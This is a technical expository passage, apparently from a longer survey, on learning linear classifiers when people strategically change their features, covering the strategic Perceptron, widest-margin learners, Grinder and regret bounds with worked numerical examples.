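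Ahmadi, Yang and Zhang nevertheless obtain a useful bound when the learner sees only z_t. They give every copy of their algorithm its own guess of the graph and run the biased vote on the graph that contains the arrows of all K candidates. Let Δ now be the degree of this combined graph, S the largest strategic dimension for any candidate, and Δ′ the largest number of arrows into a node of any candidate. The number of errors is then at most of order

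Δ(OPT + S(ln T + ln Δ′) + ln K).

This is consistent with the lower bound of K − 1, because the combined graph in that example has degree of order K even though S is only 1. The bound is therefore useful when the candidate graphs disagree about only a few arrows at each node.

The method also works when agents follow different graphs, as long as the combined graph contains all their possible moves. If the best candidate gives the wrong options for B of the agents, the bound grows by a term of order ΔB ln(TΔ′), where Δ′ now refers to the combined graph. The learner does not need to know B in advance, because it starts with a small guess and doubles it whenever it makes more errors than the guess allows.

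## People who move a bounded distance to pass a linear classifier

People can change many features, such as income and test scores, by any small amount. Each node in the manipulation graph then has infinitely many outgoing arrows, so the graph-based bounds are infinite. Linear classifiers remain learnable because the learner can work out which direction people move in.

### The best response

A linear classifier gives the features z that a person shows a score ⟨w, z⟩, where w has length 1, and accepts if the score is at least b. Suppose acceptance is worth 1 to a person with original features x, and each unit of distance costs c. The shortest way to the boundary runs in the direction of w and has length b − ⟨w, x⟩. The move is worthwhile if it costs at most 1, so nobody moves further than α = 1/c. The person shows

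- x + (b − ⟨w, x⟩)w, if b − α ≤ ⟨w, x⟩ < b
- x, otherwise.

The classifier therefore accepts everyone whose original score is at least b − α. A lender who knows the right cut-off for original scores can correct for this by announcing a cut-off α higher. The next table uses w = (0.6, 0.8), α = 0.5, and a right cut-off of 5.

| Original features | Score | Label | Response to cut-off 5 | Response to cut-off 5.5 |
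|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 5.6 | 1 | Stays, accepted | Stays, accepted |
| (3, 4.5) | 5.4 | 1 | Stays, accepted | Moves to (3.06, 4.58), accepted |
| (5, 2) | 4.6 | 0 | Moves to (5.24, 2.32), accepted | Stays, rejected |

The higher cut-off gets every decision right, but the second applicant now has to spend a fifth of what acceptance is worth.

A learner that doesn't yet know w has a harder problem, because everyone who moves ends up exactly on the boundary. With a cut-off of 5, the applicant at (5.24, 2.32) could have started anywhere on the line segment back to (4.94, 1.92). A person with label 1 whose original features are (5.24, 2.32) looks the same. So there may be no line that separates the shown points, even if one separates the originals.

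An adversary can still use binary search against a learner of thresholds even when the learner knows α, because the adversary can work out whether the announced classifier will accept a person who starts at the midpoint. The mistake bounds below therefore assume, as the ordinary Perceptron's bound does, that some unit vector v separates the original points with a margin γ.

### A stream that defeats the Perceptron

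*The Strategic Perceptron* (Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues, 2020) shows that the ordinary Perceptron can fail even with a margin. The example has α = 0.5 and three agents: A = (−1, 0) with label 0, B = (0, −1) with label 1, and C = (−0.5, −1) with label 0. A arrives first, and then B and C alternate.

1. The Perceptron starts with w = 0 and accepts A. It subtracts A from w, which gives w = (1, 0).
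2. It accepts B, which is correct.
3. C is 0.5 away from the boundary and moves to (0, −1), which is also where B stands. The Perceptron accepts C, and w becomes (1, 1).
4. B is now 0.71 away from the boundary, too far to move. The Perceptron rejects B and adds it to w, which is again (1, 0). The cycle returns to step 3.

The Perceptron makes 9,999 errors in 10,000 rounds, although the original points have a margin γ of about 0.24. If nobody moved, it would make at most 21 errors by its usual bound of (R/γ)² for points of length at most R. Ahmadi and colleagues give a similar example for the version of the Perceptron that learns a cut-off through an extra coordinate equal to 1.

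### The strategic Perceptron

Two changes are enough to repair the algorithm:

- Once w is no longer zero, the learner accepts z only if ⟨w, z⟩/|w| ≥ α.
- If it wrongly accepts an agent whose score ⟨w, z⟩/|w| is exactly α, it subtracts z − αw/|w| from w instead of z. This pulls the agent back by the largest distance it could have moved.

On the stream above, the new algorithm makes one error. After A, it has w = (1, 0) and a cut-off of 0.5, which B can just reach and the other two cannot.

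Pulling an agent back further than it moved does no harm. If an agent with label 0 moved by β ≤ α, the corrected point lies α − β behind the original, measured along w. As long as ⟨v, w⟩ is not negative, the corrected point is at least as far on the correct side of v's boundary as the original was. Moving also takes an agent with label 1 further onto its correct side. Every error therefore raises ⟨v, w⟩ by at least γ, which keeps it from becoming negative.

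The length of w grows slowly because no agent ever shows a score strictly between 0 and α. Anyone there would have moved up to α. Wrongly rejected agents therefore have scores of at most 0, while wrongly accepted ones have scores of at least 0 after the correction. As in the ordinary proof, the squared length of w then grows by at most (R + α)² per error, and the number of errors is at most

((R + α)/γ)².

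The bound is 44 for the three-agent example. For R = 1, γ = 0.1 and α = 0.5, it is 225, compared with 100 if nobody moves. Ahmadi and colleagues assume α ≤ R, so their bound is at most four times the ordinary one. The bound holds even if α is much larger than the margin.

### Unknown and unequal costs

A learner that doesn't know α can run the same algorithm with a guess α′. If anyone shows a score strictly between 0 and α′, the guess is too high. If the guess is too low by at most γ/2, the number of errors is at most

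4((R + α′ + γ/2)/γ)².

If the learner makes more errors than this, the guess is lower still. The learner can therefore run a binary search over guesses that are γ/2 apart, making on the order of (R/γ)² ln(R/γ) errors in total. For R = 1 and γ = 0.1, there are about 20 possible guesses. The learner tries at most five of them and makes at most about 1,700 errors on each. If it doesn't know γ either, it starts with a large value and halves it whenever it makes too many errors.

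The same argument covers people who can move different distances, as long as these differ by at most γ/2. The learner uses the smallest distance.

Sometimes each feature has its own price. Suppose a person can raise feature i by at most α_i if they change nothing else. The cheapest way to gain score is then to change only the feature with the largest product α_i w_i. With weights 0.6 and 0.8 and distances of 1 and 0.5, that is the first feature, even though its weight is smaller. Such a move no longer follows w, so it could go in a harmful direction. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore assume that higher values never count against a person under the correct rule. Their learner resets negative weights to zero and breaks ties between features. With α now the largest α_i, the bound in d dimensions is

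((d + 1)(R + α)² + 1)/γ²,

or 2,575 for d = 10 and the values used before. They have no general algorithm for the case where these prices are unknown.

The bounds for Euclidean costs also require the boundary to pass through the origin. Adding a constant coordinate, the usual way to meet this requirement, does not work here because agents cannot change that coordinate, so they no longer move in the direction of the extended weight vector w. Ahmadi and colleagues instead find one original data point of each label by accepting everyone until the first error and then rejecting everyone until the next. They then try points on the line between these two as the new origin. The bound becomes 16R(2R + α)²/γ³, which is 100,000 for the same values.

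### Classifiers that give people less reason to move

In *Mistake, Manipulation and Margin Guarantees in Online Strategic Classification*, Shen, Ho-Nguyen and colleagues (2024) improve this bound and extend the strategic Perceptron to other norms. They also count how many people move, because a classifier can classify everyone correctly and still force qualified people to change their features.

In one of their examples, agents at (−1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 1) have label 1, agents at (−1, −1) and (1, −1) have label 0, and α = 0.5. If the learner scores agents by their second feature alone and sets the cut-off at 0.5, every decision is correct and nobody moves. With w = (1, 2)/√5 and the same cut-off, every decision is still correct, but the agent at (−1, 1) scores 0.447 and has to move. The first classifier is better because it has the widest possible margin on the original points.

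Shen and colleagues' main algorithm looks for this classifier. It corrects the shown points as the strategic Perceptron does, computes the widest-margin classifier for all corrected points so far, and raises the cut-off by α. For Euclidean costs, the resulting w runs between the closest points of the regions spanned by the two labels, from label 0 to label 1. The correct rule separates these regions, so ⟨v, w⟩ stays positive wherever the boundary lies.

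The algorithm makes finitely many errors. With the same constants, its error bound is worse than the strategic Perceptron's by at most a logarithmic factor. If γ > α, it also causes only finitely many moves, while the strategic Perceptron can cause infinitely many. If the agents are drawn at random, the algorithm converges to the widest-margin classifier for the original data points, under the paper's assumptions. A version for Euclidean costs needs less computation because it takes one gradient step per round instead of solving the whole problem again. In tests on data from a lending platform and on synthetic data, the main algorithm generally had the fewest errors and moves and came closest to the widest-margin classifier.

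Shen and colleagues say that if γ < α, every classifier either errs or makes someone move. This is true if the boundary lies midway between the two groups before the learner raises it. An off-centre boundary needs only γ ≥ α/2 to avoid both, apart from ties. For example, suppose everyone with label 0 is at −1 on the line and everyone with label 1 is at 1, so that γ = 1, and let α = 1.5. A cut-off of 1 then causes no errors and no moves.

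### One wrong label

A single wrong label can make the strategic Perceptron err in every round, as another example from Ahmadi and colleagues shows. In it, α = 5 and the first agent is at (4, 3) with label 0. Four agents then arrive in an endless cycle: (−1, −7) with label 0, (3, 2) with label 1, (−1, 7) with label 0, and (3, −2) with label 1. Accepting everyone whose original first feature is positive would be wrong only on the first agent.

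The first update gives w = (−4, −3), which points away from the correct direction (1, 0). Pulling an agent back along w therefore moves it towards the wrong side of the correct boundary. For example, (−1, −7) becomes (3, −4), so the learner treats a point with a positive first feature as an example of label 0. After every later update, w still points away from (1, 0). Ahmadi and colleagues leave open whether a learner can match the ordinary Perceptron's guarantee, which depends on the comparator's hinge loss on the original points. *The Active and Noise-Tolerant Strategic Perceptron* (2025) is a more recent paper on noise in this setting.

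### Two kinds of regret

With arbitrary labels, the learner needs a comparator, which can be judged in two ways. External regret is computed by evaluating every rule on the points people showed in response to the learner. Stackelberg regret, used for manipulation graphs, is computed by evaluating each rule on the points people would have shown in response to that rule.

Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, prove that a learner sometimes cannot keep both small. In their example, people can move by at most 0.1, and there are two classifiers:

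- h accepts if z₁ + z₂ ≥ 1.
- h′ accepts if 0.5z₁ − z₂ + 0.25 ≥ 0.

People arrive at random with original features (0.4, 0.5), (0.6, 0.6), (0.8, 0.9) or (0.65, 0.3), with probabilities of 5%, 15%, 5% and 75%. The first two groups have label 0 and the others have label 1.

| Learner announces | Its error rate | Other rule's error rate on the points shown | Other rule's error rate if people responded to it |
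|---|---|---|---|
| h | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| h′ | 25% | 90% | 20% |

If the learner announces h in a share q of the rounds, its external regret is 0.15qT and its Stackelberg regret is 0.05(1 − q)T, on average. These cannot both grow more slowly than T. An ordinary algorithm such as Hedge, if run on the shown points, would settle on h′, because h looks far worse on the points that people show in response to h′. Over 10,000 rounds, the learner would make about 500 more errors than if it had always announced h.

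Chen and colleagues give an algorithm, Grinder, for Stackelberg regret. The learner knows that people move by at most δ, but not what they want. It sees the label and the point z that the person shows. The person's original point lies within δ of z, so every response they could make lies within 2δ of z. The learner therefore knows the loss of every rule whose boundary is further than 2δ from z, as well as the loss of the rule it announced. Grinder groups rules that have the same record of known losses and gives each group a weight, as Hedge does for single rules. It divides each observed loss by the probability of observing it, so that rules whose losses are observed less often do not gain an advantage.

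Let V be the volume of the whole space of rules divided by that of the smallest piece after T rounds. The regret is at most of order

√(T ln(TV) ln V).

For T = 10,000 and V = 10⁶, the upper bound is about 1,800, omitting constants. The lower bound, √(T ln V)/(9√2), is about 29 for the same values, though it uses a slightly different definition of the smallest piece. A binary search makes V grow exponentially with T, so the upper bound exceeds the number of rounds. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues' regret bound can also be large when a line separates the original points with a margin.

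The simulations compared Grinder with EXP3, which uses only the announced rule's loss. Each ran for 1,000 rounds, with 30 repetitions and δ from 0.05 to 0.5. The features had a standard deviation of 0.3 around means of 0.7 for label 1 and 0.4 for label 0. Grinder did better in every comparison, but its performance worsened as δ grew. Grinder also requires the volumes of many-sided regions, which are impractical to compute exactly in high dimensions. Even with a fast routine for volumes, its running time grows like T^d.

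### Keeping the loss convex

Gradient descent would be much faster, but people's responses can make a convex loss non-convex. In a slightly changed version of an example from Chen and colleagues, a person at (0.55, 0.4) has label 1 and can move by up to 0.1. The hinge loss here is 1 minus the score. It is 1 for h, because the person moves just to the boundary, and 0.875 for h′. The rule halfway between h and h′ has a loss of 0.9625, which is more than the average of the other two losses, 0.9375, so the loss is not convex.

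*Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) gives conditions that prevent this. In its model, only people with label 0 move, as when spammers disguise their messages and ordinary senders do not. Those who move want the highest possible score, whether or not it gets them accepted. The vector w may have any length up to some limit. The cost of moving is a convex function of the change z − x and is positive whenever z ≠ x. Doubling the change must multiply the cost by 2^r, for some r > 1.

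For example, if the cost is half the squared distance, the best response is z = x + w, and the score is

⟨w, x⟩ + |w|².

This score is convex in w. For label 0, the hinge and logistic losses are increasing convex functions of the score, so they are also convex in w. Convexity would fail if people with label 1 moved too. With x = 0, their hinge loss would be 1 − |w|² when |w| ≤ 1, which is concave. A cost proportional to distance would not work either, because a person whose score rises faster than the cost would keep moving forever.

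The learner knows neither the originals nor the individual costs, which may differ from person to person. After a round with label 1, it can compute the gradient of its loss. After a round with label 0, it knows only the size of the loss, so it estimates the gradient by adding a small random change to w before each round. If a share θ of the people have label 0, the Stackelberg regret against an oblivious adversary is at most of order

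√T + √d · θ^{1/4} T^{3/4}.

For d = 10 and T = 1,000,000, this bound is about 101,000 if everyone is strategic and 33,000 if 1% are, omitting constants. Dong and colleagues note that a different method achieves a bound of d^{9.5}√T, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10, that bound is better only after about 10³⁶ rounds. The paper reports no experiments.

### What people must know and do

The four methods make different demands on the people they classify and on the learner's knowledge of them.

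| Method | Who moves | Learner must know | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Perceptron | Anyone who can reach the boundary at a cost of at most 1 | α, or nothing at the price of a logarithm | ((R + α)/γ)² errors if α is known |
| Widest-margin learner | The same | α and the direction of movement | Finitely many errors, and finitely many moves if γ > α |
| Grinder | Anyone, within distance δ | δ | Regret that depends on the stream |
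| Gradient descent | Only people with label 0, to raise their scores | The general form of the costs | Regret of order √d · T^{3/4} |

The strategic Perceptron relies on qualified people, those with label 1, to move when they have to. Suppose α = 0.5 on the line, and an applicant at 0.3 with label 1 doesn't know the cut-off or refuses to game it. Once w is positive, the cut-off is 0.5, so the learner rejects this applicant every time, and its updates make w larger without changing the cut-off. If only people with label 0 ever move, some streams have no correct rule. For example, a person at −γ with label 0 can imitate a person at γ with label 1 whenever α ≥ 2γ.

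The strategic Perceptron also relies on a score of exactly α to detect a move. An agent who knows the cut-off only roughly might move slightly past it and look like one who never moved. The learner can avoid this problem by pulling back every wrongly accepted agent by α, whatever its score. The corrected score is still at least 0, and the correction still moves the agent away from the correct boundary, so the proof gives the same bound. The proof still requires agents to move in the direction of w, and by no more than α.

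Grinder assumes less about how people behave. Its model allows them any aim that keeps them within δ, and it covers people who never move. Dong and colleagues assume exact best responses and do not establish what happens when responses are only close to best. All four methods assume that people care only about the current decision. Someone who applies repeatedly might instead accept an early rejection to mislead the learner and get an easier classifier later.
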